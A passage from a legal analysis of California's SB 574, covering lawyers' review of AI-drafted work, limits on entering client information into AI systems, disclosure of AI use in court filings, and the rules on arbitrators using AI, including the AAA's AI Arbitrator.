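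The ban requires more than the duty to verify does. In this example, a firm might show through extensive testing that its system almost never makes a drafting error, and argue that the testing was a reasonable step to verify accuracy. The ban would still require a lawyer to exercise judgment on the particular lease. It also covers questions that have no accurate answer to check, such as whether a client should accept a settlement or risk a trial.

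An AI agent might draft a motion, attach the exhibits and submit everything through the court's electronic filing system. If no lawyer read the motion first, the responsible lawyer has broken the ban under either interpretation and ignored the State Bar's guidance. If a lawyer read and approved the final version, submitting it is a clerical step, like asking an assistant to take it to the courthouse. The rules are less clear for routine papers, such as a notice that a firm has moved offices. The notice involves almost no legal judgment, so letting an agent file it without a lawyer's review may not break the statute, but the guidance makes no exception for it.

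### AI-native law firms

The choice between the readings matters most to AI-native law firms, which build their practice around AI from the start. Their promise, according to Fraser, is that AI will prepare research and documents for attorneys to review. That business model would be illegal in California under the broad reading but legal under the narrow one. Even then, the number of lawyers would limit how much work a firm could take on, since each piece would need a lawyer's judgment.

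A lawyer at such a firm who approves 120 contracts in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. That may be enough for a two-page confidentiality agreement on the firm's usual terms, but not for a 40-page lease. The statute sets no minimum review time, and the guidance calls only for "meaningful" review, so a firm that wants to work at this speed would be wise to sort documents by risk and spend much more time on the unusual ones.

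There is a serious argument against requiring a lawyer for every document. If AI drafts simple contracts as reliably as an average lawyer, review raises the price without improving quality much, and some people will go without help because they can't afford it. The committee distrusted unsupervised AI because it tends to hallucinate. That reason weakens as the tools improve, but the ban has no exception for reliable systems. The better defense of the ban is that clients who hire a lawyer expect a licensed person to consider their situation, and that person can notice when the client has asked for the wrong document.

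The ban applies only to attorneys, so it does not cover a technology company that sells AI-written contracts directly to the public with no lawyer involved. The company is still subject to the older prohibition on practicing law without a license, as the website in *Reynoso* was. But the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether software alone can practice law, so a company that avoids advertising legal expertise has a better argument than that website had that it is not practicing law. A law firm selling the same contracts would have to pay a lawyer to review them.

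## Keeping client information out of AI systems

Under Section 6068.1, an attorney who uses generative AI must not enter "confidential, personal identifying, and other nonpublic information" into a system unless access to that information is limited to the attorney and to authorized people who have to keep it confidential, according to the enacted text on GovBuddy. A lawyer who keeps full control of the legal work can still violate the section by pasting a client's file into a system without these limits. The vendor's employees might read the file, or a model trained on it might reproduce part of it for another user.

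### The wording of the test

"Enter" covers typing, pasting and uploading. It is less clear whether an attorney "enters" a document that an AI agent fetches from the firm's files. A court should probably hold that the attorney does, because the attorney gave the agent access to the files. Otherwise the ban would exempt the tools that take in the most client information. The ban covers only what "the attorney inputs", so a client who pastes the lawyer's letter into a chatbot does not violate it.

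"Access" seems to mean that someone could see the information, so a lawyer may breach the rule even if nobody else ever opens the chat. But a system can restrict access and still be hackable. It also should not matter that a court could order the vendor to hand over data, since a court could order the law firm to do the same.

The people with access must be "authorized by the attorney" and "under obligations to protect the confidentiality of the information". A vendor's engineer who has signed a confidentiality agreement with the vendor meets the second condition but not necessarily the first. The text does not specify whether the attorney must approve each person or can approve a group, such as the vendor's support staff, by contract. Approving a group is probably enough, because customers of an online service rarely know which engineers work on it.

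Whether clicking "I agree" authorizes anyone is less clear. The State Bar of California notes in its guidance that a user may accept a product's terms simply by using it. If that counted as authorization, almost everyone would be authorized.

The attorney's duty to verify AI output requires only "reasonable steps", but the access test has no reasonableness standard. An attorney who reasonably but wrongly believed that a vendor's staff could not see client files would still fail it.

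### How the test changed

The Senate's text barred the same kinds of information from any "public" generative AI system, a phrase the Senate Judiciary Committee traced to Standard 10.80. Farella Braun + Martel observed in May that this did not cover "private" or "closed" tools. But the bill did not define "public", and a chatbot that anyone can sign up for but that keeps each user's chats behind a password could count as public or private.

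The June amendments supplied a definition. As the successive versions on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site show, a system was public if it did either of these things:

- It let anyone see the data other than the attorney who entered it and people that attorney had authorized.
- It used the data to train an AI system without the attorney's authorization.

The July amendments replaced this definition with the access test, and the August amendments deleted the word "public", leaving access as the only criterion. The enacted test is stricter than the June definition because it also requires an authorized person to have a duty of confidentiality, but looser because it does not mention training.

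Training still matters if it gives someone else access. The State Bar's guidance describes the risk that information a lawyer enters will appear in a model's answer to another user, who is not authorized to see it. It would be difficult to prove that this happened with a particular lawyer's prompt. The June definition avoided that problem by making unauthorized training enough on its own.

### What information the ban covers

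The statute defines personal identifying information as including:

- driver's license numbers;
- dates of birth;
- Social Security numbers;
- identification numbers from national and state criminal-record systems;
- phone numbers and addresses of court staff and of the parties, witnesses and victims in a case;
- medical or psychiatric information;
- financial information;
- account numbers;
- any other content that a court has sealed or that a court rule or statute makes confidential.

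The list omits names and email addresses, but "includes" normally means that a list is not complete. Some entries are very broad. Read alone, "medical information" would cover the injuries described in a published court decision, so a lawyer could not paste that decision into a chatbot for a summary. The phrase "other nonpublic information" suggests a narrower reading, because "other" implies that the earlier entries also cover only nonpublic information.

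The word "nonpublic" extends the ban beyond clients' secrets and personal details. If a rival company hands over an unreleased product design as evidence in a lawsuit, the design is not the client's secret and identifies no person, but it is nonpublic. Removing names may not help. If a lawyer tells a chatbot that "Company A" plans to close its factory in May, the plan is still nonpublic. The lawyer can still ask a general question about how much notice an employer must give before closing a factory.

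Taken literally, the word would even cover a lawyer's own unpublished article, which the lawyer might want a chatbot to proofread. But courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and a judge could do so here to exclude harmless material.

ComplexDiscovery compared the statutory list to a data classification schedule and suggested that security teams would write controls on prompts to match it. A firm can't rely on a filter alone, because software can detect a Social Security number fairly easily but is much less likely to detect that a factory closure is a secret.

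The August amendments also changed "or" to "and" in the phrase "confidential, personal identifying, or other nonpublic information". A lawyer accused of a breach could argue that the ban now covers only information that is all three at once. Under that reading, the ban would not cover the factory plan, because it identifies nobody. The lawyer could add that courts usually assume an amendment has a purpose, and that the bill's official digest made the same change.

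The argument should fail. A sign that reads "no dogs and cats" bars a dog even without a cat. Later in the same sentence, the statute refers to access to "confidential, personal identifying, or other nonpublic information", which makes sense only if each kind counts separately. The narrow reading would also leave many client secrets unprotected, even though the rule lists confidential information first. Even if a court accepted that reading, the older duties of confidentiality would still cover the client's plan.

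### Four ways of using AI

The table applies the three versions of the test to four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Senate's text | June definition | Enacted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free consumer chatbot | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Paid personal account, training switched off | Unclear | Probably barred, because the vendor's staff can see chats | Probably barred, for the same reason |
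| Business contract that lets the vendor's staff review data | Probably allowed | Allowed if signing the contract authorizes them | Allowed if the contract also binds them to confidentiality |
| Model on the firm's own machines | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the firm controls who has access |

Free chatbots are the clearest example of AI systems that can expose client information. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), human reviewers, including some from outside companies, read a portion of users' chats to improve the service. Google disconnects the chats from users' accounts before sending them to those companies, but a pasted witness statement can still identify the witness. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. It warns users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see.

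Even if a lawyer pays for a personal account and switches off training, other people may still see client information entered there. OpenAI says its authorized staff and service providers may look at a consumer's content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, and improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason. When activity saving is off, Google normally keeps chats for 72 hours and does not train on them, but human reviewers may still see some for safety reasons.

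A lawyer with such an account could argue that accepting the terms authorized these people, and that OpenAI requires its service providers to protect confidentiality. That defense would be weak if the lawyer accepted the terms without reading them. OpenAI also tells consumers not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review.

A business contract is much safer, even if the vendor's staff can sometimes see the data. OpenAI's business terms let it share a customer's confidential information only with employees, contractors and agents who need to know it and have confidentiality obligations at least as strict as the contract's. This limit closely matches the access test. The lawyer should still check that the contract treats prompts and uploaded files as confidential information. The firm, rather than the individual attorney, usually signs the contract, but a court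 would probably let a firm authorize people on its lawyers' behalf.

OpenAI (2026) also promises not to train on data from its business plans by default. This promise does not settle who can see the data, which is what matters under the statute, though lawyers may take it as the main assurance because vendors advertise it. Customers on the Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu plans can control how long OpenAI keeps their data. The statute does not regulate retention, but deleting files sooner leaves less for anyone to see.

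A firm can avoid outside vendors by running a downloadable model on its own computers. It then has to control access by its own staff and any technicians it hires. Suppose the firm has barred a new associate from a case because they used to work for the opposing side. A shared AI system that lets the associate search the case files fails the test, because nobody authorized that access. Client information can also leave the firm if the model includes it in web searches.

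A lawyer who types a client's secret into an ordinary search page with an AI summary may also fail the test if a court treats the whole page as one generative AI system.

### Client consent and the older duties

Section 6068(e) of California's Business and Professions Code already required attorneys to keep their clients' confidences and secrets, and Rule 1.6 of the Rules of Professional Conduct generally forbids revealing them without the client's informed consent. The State Bar's guidance applies these duties to AI. A lawyer must not enter a client's confidential information into a product that may present material risks to confidentiality or security, unless the client gives informed consent to those risks.

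The guidance requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to find out how a product collects, uses, stores and discloses information. General marketing promises are not enough. Lawyers may need to read the terms of use and privacy policy, and sometimes to consult a security expert.

The guidance is more demanding for AI agents, which may have continuous access to a firm's email, calendars and client files. A badly configured agent could carry information from one client's case into another's. The lawyer must limit what the agent can access, monitor it, and prevent it from sending client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. This advice is also useful under SB 574, because the bill also covers documents the agent fetches itself.

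The new section differs from these duties in three ways: it protects people who are not clients, such as witnesses and victims; it applies a fixed rule about access rather than a judgment about risk; and it has no exception for consent.

A client's consent therefore probably does not override the access test. The statute refers to people authorized "by the attorney", not by the client. The Legislature wrote the test after the State Bar had approved its guidance with the consent exception, and did not copy the exception. A client who consents to one use of a secret has not made it public, so it remains "nonpublic information", though a lawyer could argue that the client should be able to give up confidentiality because it exists for the client's benefit. Consent also can't cover a witness's medical records, which are not the client's to give away.

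Oddly, this means a lawyer may not put a client's contract into a free chatbot, even with the client's written permission, though the client may do so and send the lawyer the answer.

Oakland Privacy defended a rule of this kind in the letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, calling consent "somewhat irrelevant" because of the pressure that a lawsuit puts on people. That concern is fair for a frightened defendant who will sign whatever the lawyer hands over, but much less convincing for a company with its own legal department, or for someone who wants a lease and is not in a lawsuit. Clients also make more serious decisions under the same pressure, such as whether to settle, and the law addresses that pressure by requiring lawyers to explain the choice.

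The group's second reason was that anyone can use public AI systems. Anyone can use Gemini, but that does not let them read a lawyer's chats with it. The enacted test is more precise because it depends on who can see the information. A better reason for limiting consent is that a case file often contains other people's secrets, and nobody asks those people for their consent. The Legislature could have addressed that concern and still let clients consent when the information is only about themselves.

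A lawyer whose AI tool passes the access test must still meet the older duties. A vendor might bind its staff to secrecy but have poor security, which the guidance treats as a confidentiality risk in itself. A client may tell the lawyer not to use AI, and the lawyer must comply. Farella Braun + Martel warned that using even a private tool might require the client's informed consent. The firm was writing about the earlier text, but the warning still holds because SB 574 did not repeal the duties behind it.

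### Protective orders in New York

Courts can set similar limits in individual cases through protective orders, which restrict what the parties may do with evidence they receive from each other. ComplexDiscovery reported that the blogger Michael Berman had found five such orders from August 2026 in federal criminal cases in the Southern District of New York, including *United States v. Marrow* and *United States v. Spatola*. Each barred the parties from submitting the evidence to publicly accessible AI tools, or to tools that retain what users submit and train on it.

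ComplexDiscovery described this line as close to the one in SB 574, but it is closer to the June definition, because the orders mention training and the enacted law does not. The same product could therefore be acceptable under one and not the other. A business tool that trains a model on a firm's files, but keeps both within the firm, could pass the law's access test and still violate one of these orders. A paid personal account with training switched off might comply with an order, if the court did not consider it publicly accessible, but would probably fail the access test.

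The orders bind only the parties to those cases, while SB 574 applies to attorneys generally. Both were consent orders, whose terms the parties agreed to, so they show what lawyers will accept but not what a judge would impose on someone who objected. ComplexDiscovery expects opposing lawyers to ask for similar terms elsewhere. A California lawyer who agrees to them will have to check each AI product against both the order and the statute.

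### Privilege

Confidentiality limits what a lawyer may reveal voluntarily. Privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer when the other side demands them. Section 6068.1 does not mention privilege, so failing the access test does not automatically end the privilege.

A commentary in the Daily Journal argues that anything a client or lawyer types into an AI chat may be open to discovery by the other side, because Section 954 of the Evidence Code protects communications between client and lawyer, and an AI provider is neither. The argument is strongest when a client asks a chatbot for legal advice without involving a lawyer. It is weaker when a lawyer uses AI to help a client, because California's definition of a confidential communication allows disclosure to third parties where reasonably necessary for the lawyer's work. A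 lawyer can more easily argue that disclosure was reasonably necessary if it was to a vendor with a contractual duty of secrecy than if it was to a free chatbot whose reviewers read some of the chats.

The commentary also warns about work product, the material a lawyer prepares for a client. California gives absolute protection to writings that reflect an attorney's impressions and qualified protection to other work product. The commentary argues that uploading drafts or strategy risks waiving that protection, or at least letting the other side discover the prompts and answers. Whether a lawyer waives protection may depend on who receives the material, since sharing it with someone who must keep it secret is much easier to defend than giving it to someone who may use it freely. A lawyer who complies with the access test will therefore be better able to protect work product, though a court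 could still find a waiver on other grounds.

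## Telling the court that AI was used

Section 6068.1 requires an attorney who uses generative AI to assist in the practice of law to disclose that use "to the court for all documents submitted to the court", according to the enacted text on GovBuddy. This applies even if the attorney has checked every citation and kept every client secret. If the attorney uses AI to create content for the public, the same sentence requires the attorney only to "consider whether to disclose" it.

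The Senate's text had only the weaker duty. Bloomberg Law reported in January that lawyers "wouldn't necessarily have to disclose" their use of AI. The amendments printed on 2 July added the duty to tell the court. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which adopted them, did not explain the addition or include it in its list of agreed changes.

The duty is easy to overlook. Neither the bill's official digest nor the list of attorneys' duties that Carolino published in October mentions it. The Assembly's floor analysis of the 13 August text, which appears on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site, combined the two duties into a requirement to tell the court about AI used for public content. The bill never contained that requirement.

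### How much use counts

The statute sets no minimum amount of use, and it doesn't specify whether AI has to write part of the document or only help with it. There are at least three ways to read it:

- The attorney must disclose only if AI wrote some of the words in the document.
- The attorney must disclose if AI helped with the document in any way, including research.
- An attorney who uses AI anywhere in their practice must disclose that with every document, even one prepared without it.

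The statute's wording weighs against the narrowest reading. Its clause on public content applies only if AI is "used to create" the content, while its clause on courts, in the same sentence, has no such limit. California Courts' *Use AI?* (2026), an article on the court system's news site, supports the narrowest reading by describing the duty as covering AI that attorneys use "to produce court-submitted documents", but this is a journalist's paraphrase.

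The Assembly Appropriations Committee also seems to have thought that lawyers would have to disclose using AI for research, since it expected AI features in legal research platforms to affect "the volume of court disclosures". The remark is not conclusive, because some of those platforms also draft documents.

The broadest reading relies on the words "all documents". A judge would have little reason to adopt it, because a notice on a document prepared without AI would mislead the court. The best reading is therefore that any use of AI in preparing a document requires a notice, and a cautious lawyer should follow this reading until a court decides otherwise.

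The table applies the two plausible readings to some common uses.

| Use of AI | If only AI's words count | If any help counts |
|---|---|---|
| A grammar tool built on a language model corrects a comma | Probably no notice | Notice |
| The same tool rewrites a paragraph | Notice | Notice |
| A research service's AI summary leads the lawyer to a case, which the lawyer reads and writes about unaided | No notice | Notice |
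| AI drafts a whole motion, and the lawyer reviews it | Notice | Notice |

The case for disclosure is weakest when a lawyer uses AI only to correct a comma. A tool that could have rewritten the brief counts as generative AI even if it only fixed the punctuation, and many word processors now include such tools. The statute has no exception for trivial uses, though a lawyer who didn't disclose one could cite a maxim in California's Civil Code, "The law disregards trifles", and would probably never face a complaint.

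The research summary is a harder example because it can affect the argument. An AI summary might leave out the best case for the other side, and a lawyer who relied on it to choose what to read would not know the case was missing. If disclosure is meant to tell the judge where AI might have introduced an error, using AI to summarize research matters more than using it to rewrite a sentence.

Everyone should agree that the AI-drafted motion needs a notice, but that notice can be identical to the one for a motion in which AI only changed a comma. The statute requires the attorney to disclose "the use" of AI, but not its extent, the name of the tool, or the parts of the document it affected. A judge who reads "counsel used generative AI in preparing this motion" will not know which of the four situations in the table applies.

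### Which documents, and in what form

The disclosure duty covers documents "submitted" to a court, while the rule on personally verifying citations covers papers "filed" in one. "Submitted" seems broader, and probably includes a draft order that a lawyer emails to a judge's clerk, and perhaps a letter asking to move a hearing. It also includes discovery motions, which Section 128.7 excludes. Discovery responses that go only to the other side need no notice unless someone later attaches them to a filing.

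The duty to disclose is less clear for evidence, because an exhibit is a document submitted to the court but the duty falls on an attorney who uses AI. If a client wrote an email with ChatGPT and the lawyer attaches it as evidence, the lawyer has not used AI to make it. A lawyer who has AI translate a contract or build a timeline from 400 messages, and then submits the result, has used AI and should disclose it. An expert's declaration written with AI falls between these cases, since the attorney may have had no part in writing it. But a judge who found out later would want to know why nobody mentioned it, so lawyers should ask their experts whether they used AI.

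The statute does not prescribe a form for the notice. The Appropriations Committee expected disclosures "accompanying filed documents", which suggests a notice with each document. A single notice at the start of a case, covering all later filings, would arguably satisfy the words "for all documents", but a judge reading a motion a year later may not remember it. SB 574 requires the Judicial Council to revisit its standard for judges, but not to write a form for lawyers. As of early December 2026, neither the council nor any California court appears to have issued a form, rule or local order to implement the duty.

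In the meantime, a sentence above the signature should be enough, such as "Counsel used generative AI in preparing this document." A firm should not print that sentence on every filing automatically, because it would be false for some of them. Firms will also need a way to tell the person filing a document that AI was used. If an associate uses AI for research and the partner who files the brief doesn't know, the associate has a duty to disclose but may have no control over the final document. A question on the firm's filing checklist would solve this.

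The date of submission probably matters more than the date of use. If a lawyer drafts a motion with AI in December 2026 and files it on 4 January 2027, including the notice is safer, because the duty applies to documents submitted to the court and the law will be in force by then.

### Content for the public

The clause on public content comes from Standard 10.80, which advises judges to consider disclosing AI use in anything they provide to the public. That could include a judge's rulings, but for a lawyer it most naturally means articles, newsletters, advertisements and press statements. A letter to one client is hard to describe as "content provided to the public", and the lawyer's duty to keep clients informed is a better reason to tell them about AI use.

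A lawyer complies by considering whether to disclose the use of AI, even if they decide not to. To discipline a lawyer under this clause, the State Bar would have to show that the lawyer never considered disclosure, which would be very hard without an admission. The clause may still prompt firms to adopt a disclosure policy. Disclosure is most useful where people could otherwise be misled, as when visitors to a firm's website might mistake a chat assistant for a lawyer. Rule 7.1 of the Rules of Professional Conduct forbids misleading communications about a lawyer's services, so the worst cases were prohibited before SB 574.

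### Would the notice help judges?

Umberg told the Privacy Committee on 1 July that the bill "just adds transparency to the use of artificial intelligence", as ComplexDiscovery reported from a machine-generated transcript. He was describing the whole bill, but the remark fits this duty best. A judge or opposing lawyer who knows that AI was used can check the citations more closely. The opposing lawyers in *Noland* apparently noticed none of the invented quotations, and a notice might have made them look. Having to write the notice may also remind a lawyer to check the draft first, although nobody seems to have tested that.

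Disclosure also helps after an error. In the Florida case where two lawyers disclosed their AI use only under court order, the judge would not have had to order disclosure if they had already filed a notice.

The main objection is that a notice loses its value when nearly everyone has to give one. Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs, and 20 of them cite a case that AI invented. If lawyers used AI for 200 of the briefs, a judge who checked only those would find a fake case in one of every 10. If lawyers used AI for 950, the judge would find one in about every 48, hardly better than the one in 50 expected from checking briefs at random. California is probably moving toward the second situation, especially if using AI for research counts.

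The best local evidence is a Stanford study described in KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). The study found signs of AI-assisted writing in over a third of this year's new civil cases in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection. The researchers say their study is the first to measure this in state trial courts. It looked for traces of AI in the writing, so it could not count lawyers who used AI only for research.

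The study also found that AI drafting was especially common among people without lawyers, and Section 6068.1 does not apply to them. A judge could therefore receive a carefully checked motion with an AI notice from one side and an unchecked AI-written complaint with no notice from the other. AI use is also hard to detect because ordinary detectors perform poorly on legal vocabulary and boilerplate, and the researchers expect detection to get harder. A lawyer who leaves out the notice is unlikely to be caught unless something else goes wrong.

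Disclosure could also reveal protected work product. A list of prompts could reveal a great deal about strategy, such as which weaknesses in the client's case the lawyer asked about, while a bare statement that counsel used AI reveals almost nothing. This is a good reason to read the statute as requiring lawyers to disclose only that they used AI, and for courts that write their own forms not to ask for prompts. But such a notice, though safest for the client, is the least useful to the judge.

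Lawyers already had to be honest with courts, but no statewide rule required them to volunteer that they had used AI. Morgan Lewis' *California Courts Adopt Rule Governing the State's Generative AI Use* (2025) had recommended that lawyers consider doing so, advice that would have been unnecessary if the law had already required it. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* quotes Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology, who called SB 574 largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules, which is a fair description of much of the bill but less so of this duty.

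Lawyers must also disclose far more than the courts do. Under Rule 10.430, a court's AI policy must require disclosure if the final version of a work for the public "consists entirely of generative AI outputs", according to Mondaq's *California Courts Announce New AI Regulations*. The rule therefore doesn't require disclosure for an AI-written announcement if a court employee changed one paragraph, but a lawyer who writes a brief and has AI improve one paragraph must disclose it. The Assembly amendments that added the disclosure duty for lawyers to SB 574 also removed one for judges.

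### Experiments on disclosure and trust

Lawyers may also fear that judges will think less of a brief that carries the notice, and research on other kinds of work gives them some reason to. *The transparency dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged people or organizations that had done some task, such as grading students' work. Those who were told about the AI use consistently trusted the person or organization less than those who weren't. Students' trust in a professor, for example, was about 16% lower when the professor disclosed using AI for grading.

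In the same research, disclosing AI use also reduced trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a lawyer can't expect a judge to ignore the notice just because the law requires it. Rewording the disclosure did not remove the effect either. But people were trusted even less when someone else exposed their use of AI. That gives lawyers a practical reason to comply, although a weaker one if they expect never to be caught.

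Readers may react more to the AI label than to the quality of the writing. *Objection Overruled!* (Eike Schneiders and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on legal advice with 288 members of the public. When participants did not know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on advice from a language model than advice from a lawyer. The experiments did not test briefs, and willingness to act on advice does not show that it was correct. But the result makes it less likely that readers in the other experiments were simply reacting to worse work.

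Neither study tested judges, and there seems to be no published experiment in which judges read the same brief with and without an AI notice. Judges might react less strongly than students, because they are trained to decide cases on the arguments and can look up the authorities. They might also react more strongly, because many have had to deal with fake citations.

The objection about prejudice also conflicts with the objection that everyone will have to give the notice. If nearly every brief includes the notice, a judge can't hold it against one side. Prejudice is most likely in the first months of 2027, when some lawyers will comply and others won't have heard of the duty, and in cases where only one side has a lawyer.

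### What other courts require

Individual federal judges began issuing orders on AI in 2023. Judge Brantley Starr in Texas required lawyers to certify either that AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person would check anything it had drafted. In Los Angeles, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. required a party that used AI to generate any portion of a filing to attach a separate declaration disclosing the use and certifying that the filer had checked the content. His order was clearer than SB 574 about when disclosure was required, since "generate any portion" leaves out research, and about what form it had to take.

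In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed a similar court-wide rule. It would have required lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had reviewed everything it generated for accuracy. Many of the lawyers who commented objected that existing rules already covered the problem. In June 2024 the court announced that it would not adopt the rule, and warned that using AI would not excuse a filing that otherwise deserved sanctions.

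New York and Connecticut have recently emphasized checking AI output rather than disclosing its use. New York's courts issued a guide in October 2026 that does not require lawyers to disclose AI use but does require them to verify every citation and keep a record that they did so, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026). Connecticut's judges require filers to independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that AI produces, and filers who don't may face sanctions that could end a case. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that the requirement also applies to people without lawyers, whom SB 574 does not cover.

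No precise current count of such orders exists, but Holland & Hart wrote in September 2026 that "dozens" of federal and state courts had adopted orders requiring both disclosure and citation checks. The firm argued that a statute improves on this patchwork because it is uniform, which is only partly true for disclosure. SB 574 imposes the same duty across California but leaves the form of disclosure open, so courts could end up asking for different things.

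Certification is the more useful of the two approaches, because a judge mainly needs to know whether someone checked the brief. SB 574 requires lawyers to check the brief and disclose the use of AI, but not to certify that they checked. Lawyers can easily add a sentence to the notice naming the attorney who verified the citations. That might reduce the distrust, though the experiments on rewording suggest that it would not eliminate it.

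### California lawyers in federal court

SB 574 does not define "the court". ComplexDiscovery pointed out before the bill passed that the text leaves unclear whether the duty applies when a California lawyer appears in a federal court that already has its own AI order.

There is a fairly strong case that the duty applies in federal court. Section 6068.1 regulates lawyers rather than courts, and it does not limit "the court" to California courts. Some federal courts also adopt the state's standards for lawyers. The local rules of the Central District of California, which includes Los Angeles, require attorneys to comply with the State Bar Act, and Section 6068.1 will be part of that act. A federal judge there could therefore enforce the duty under the court's own rules.

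The argument against a state disclosure requirement for federal filings is that federal courts control what goes into those filings. A state can't make a federal clerk accept a form, and a federal judge who had decided against requiring disclosure might object to a state law that required it. But a one-sentence notice would rarely conflict with a federal order. A lawyer can usually comply with both the state requirement and the judge's order by following the order on the form of disclosure and adding the sentence if the order doesn't call for disclosure.

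It is less clear whether a California lawyer must disclose AI use when appearing in another state. Under Rule 8.5 of the Rules of Professional Conduct, the State Bar generally applies the conduct rules of the place where the court sits. In New York, that suggests the lawyer wouldn't have to disclose. But Rule 8.5 is about which rules of professional conduct apply, and Section 6068.1 is a statute, so the lawyer can't be sure that Rule 8.5 covers it. Disclosing would be the cautious choice unless it could hurt the client.

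The duty does not appear to cover federal agencies, because they are not courts. IPWatchdog's *Verify, Don’t Delegate* (2026), a November notice for a seminar on patent practice, says the provisions on court filings "do not map neatly" onto applications to the patent office. A California patent lawyer can probably file an AI-assisted application there without a notice under SB 574, but would need one in a later lawsuit over the patent if the duty applies in that court.

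## Arbitrators and judges

Papers that go only to an arbitrator need no AI notice under Section 6068.1, because an arbitrator is not a court. SB 574 regulates the arbitrator's own use of AI instead. Section 1282.1, in the enacted text on GovBuddy, contains two prohibitions:

- An arbitrator may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool.
- Before relying on AI-generated information that is not in the record, an arbitrator must make "appropriate disclosures" to the parties and give them a chance to comment "as far as practical".

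The section also preserves an arbitrator's duties of neutrality, competence and diligence. It covers every arbitrator, including one that a single party appoints to a three-person panel.

The record is the evidence and argument the parties have presented to the arbitrator. Suppose an arbitrator in a construction dispute asks a chatbot how long concrete must cure before it can bear a load. If the evidence doesn't cover the point, the arbitrator must tell the parties before relying on the answer. The statute doesn't define "appropriate disclosures", but the parties can't usefully comment on an answer they haven't seen, so the arbitrator should show them the question and the answer. The words "as far as practical" qualify only the chance to comment, so the arbitrator must disclose even when there is no time for a response.

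An AI summary of the parties' own documents is harder to classify, because the documents are in the record but the summary isn't. If the summary only condenses the documents, the parties have already had a chance to address its content. But it may also include an inference that neither side argued, such as that a contractor knew about a defect in March, so a cautious arbitrator would share the summary with the parties.

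The rule on outside information also limits how broadly a court can read the ban on delegation. It lets an arbitrator rely on information from AI after telling the parties, so that reliance alone can't count as delegating the decision.

### What the August cuts removed

The Senate's text had four more rules for arbitrators, which the Assembly deleted on 13 August. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had said the list used "various synonyms for 'delegate'". That description was fair for some of the rules but not all.

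The remaining text most clearly implies the ban on letting AI replace the arbitrator's "independent analysis of the facts, the law, and the evidence." Analyzing a case is most of deciding it, so an arbitrator who leaves the analysis to AI has delegated part of the decision-making process.

The Senate version also barred arbitrators from giving AI any task that "could influence procedural or substantive decisions", which went further than the surviving ban. For example, having AI sort 3,000 invoices by date could influence a decision if the tool misplaces one, even though the tool isn't making the decision. An arbitrator can argue that the Legislature cut the sentence to permit such tasks. A party could reply that legislators cut it only because it was repetitive, so nothing changed. The arbitrator has the better argument, because the ordinary meaning of "decisionmaking process" does not include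 clerical work.

Another deleted rule barred arbitrators from assuming that sources exist, or that AI has described them accurately, if the tool can't cite them in a way anyone can check. The word "delegate" doesn't clearly cover this. The duty of reasonable competence probably does, since an arbitrator who cites a case without looking it up is careless whether or not the citation came from AI. But Section 1282.1 contains nothing like the attorney's duty to verify AI output.

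The last deletion removed the sentence making arbitrators responsible for "all aspects of an award". That sentence would have added little, because arbitrators already answer professionally for the awards they sign. It would not have let a losing party claim damages, since courts generally give arbitrators immunity from lawsuits over their decisions.

### The AI arbitrator

The product most affected by the ban is the AI Arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large nonprofit that administers arbitrations. The AAA launched it in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes without live witnesses. According to the Assembly committee, the AI Arbitrator was trained on more than 1,500 past decisions to predict how a human arbitrator would have ruled.

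Both sides must agree to use it. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), they "consent to have the AI Arbitrator make a preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator then reviews. Those rules, together with the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a page describing the service, set out this process:

1. The party bringing the claim files it online and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The other party has 10 business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the money, and the dispute goes to ordinary arbitration if the parties had already agreed to use the AAA.
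2. The parties take turns submitting arguments, evidence and legal authority, with 10 business days for each submission.
3. The AI summarizes each side's claims, exhibits and authorities, and the parties check the summaries. It also writes an account of the case with a timeline and a list of key issues, on which the parties can comment.
4. The AI selects one human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. That person must disclose possible conflicts of interest, and the AAA replaces anyone to whom a party objects on a permitted ground, such as bias.
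5. The AI summarizes the key issues for the human arbitrator to edit. It then analyzes them, and the arbitrator can give feedback.
6. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons, including any damages and legal fees. The human arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it.
7. The human arbitrator signs the award, which is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

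The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so they can't tell how much the human arbitrator changed.

The AAA has since opened the service to commercial disputes. In April 2026 the law firm Dechert wrote that the service would expand beyond construction later in the year. The AAA also offers a Resolution Simulator, announced in March (American Arbitration Association, 2026), which gives one party a simulated decision based on the same reasoning. Section 1282.1 doesn't apply to the simulator, because no arbitrator is involved. An attorney who uploads a client's documents to it still has to meet the access test.

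The AAA does not appear to have published how many cases the AI Arbitrator has handled. Bridget McCormack, then its chief executive, said that requests had flooded in after the launch. The AAA says the tool cuts costs by 35–45% and time by 20–25%. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported a larger cut in time, from 60–75 days to 30–45, which would be at least 40%. The rules allow more time than that, since parties who use every deadline in full in a case without a counterclaim would take 45 business days, or nine weeks, plus the time for comments on the AI's summaries.

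### Approving a machine-drafted award

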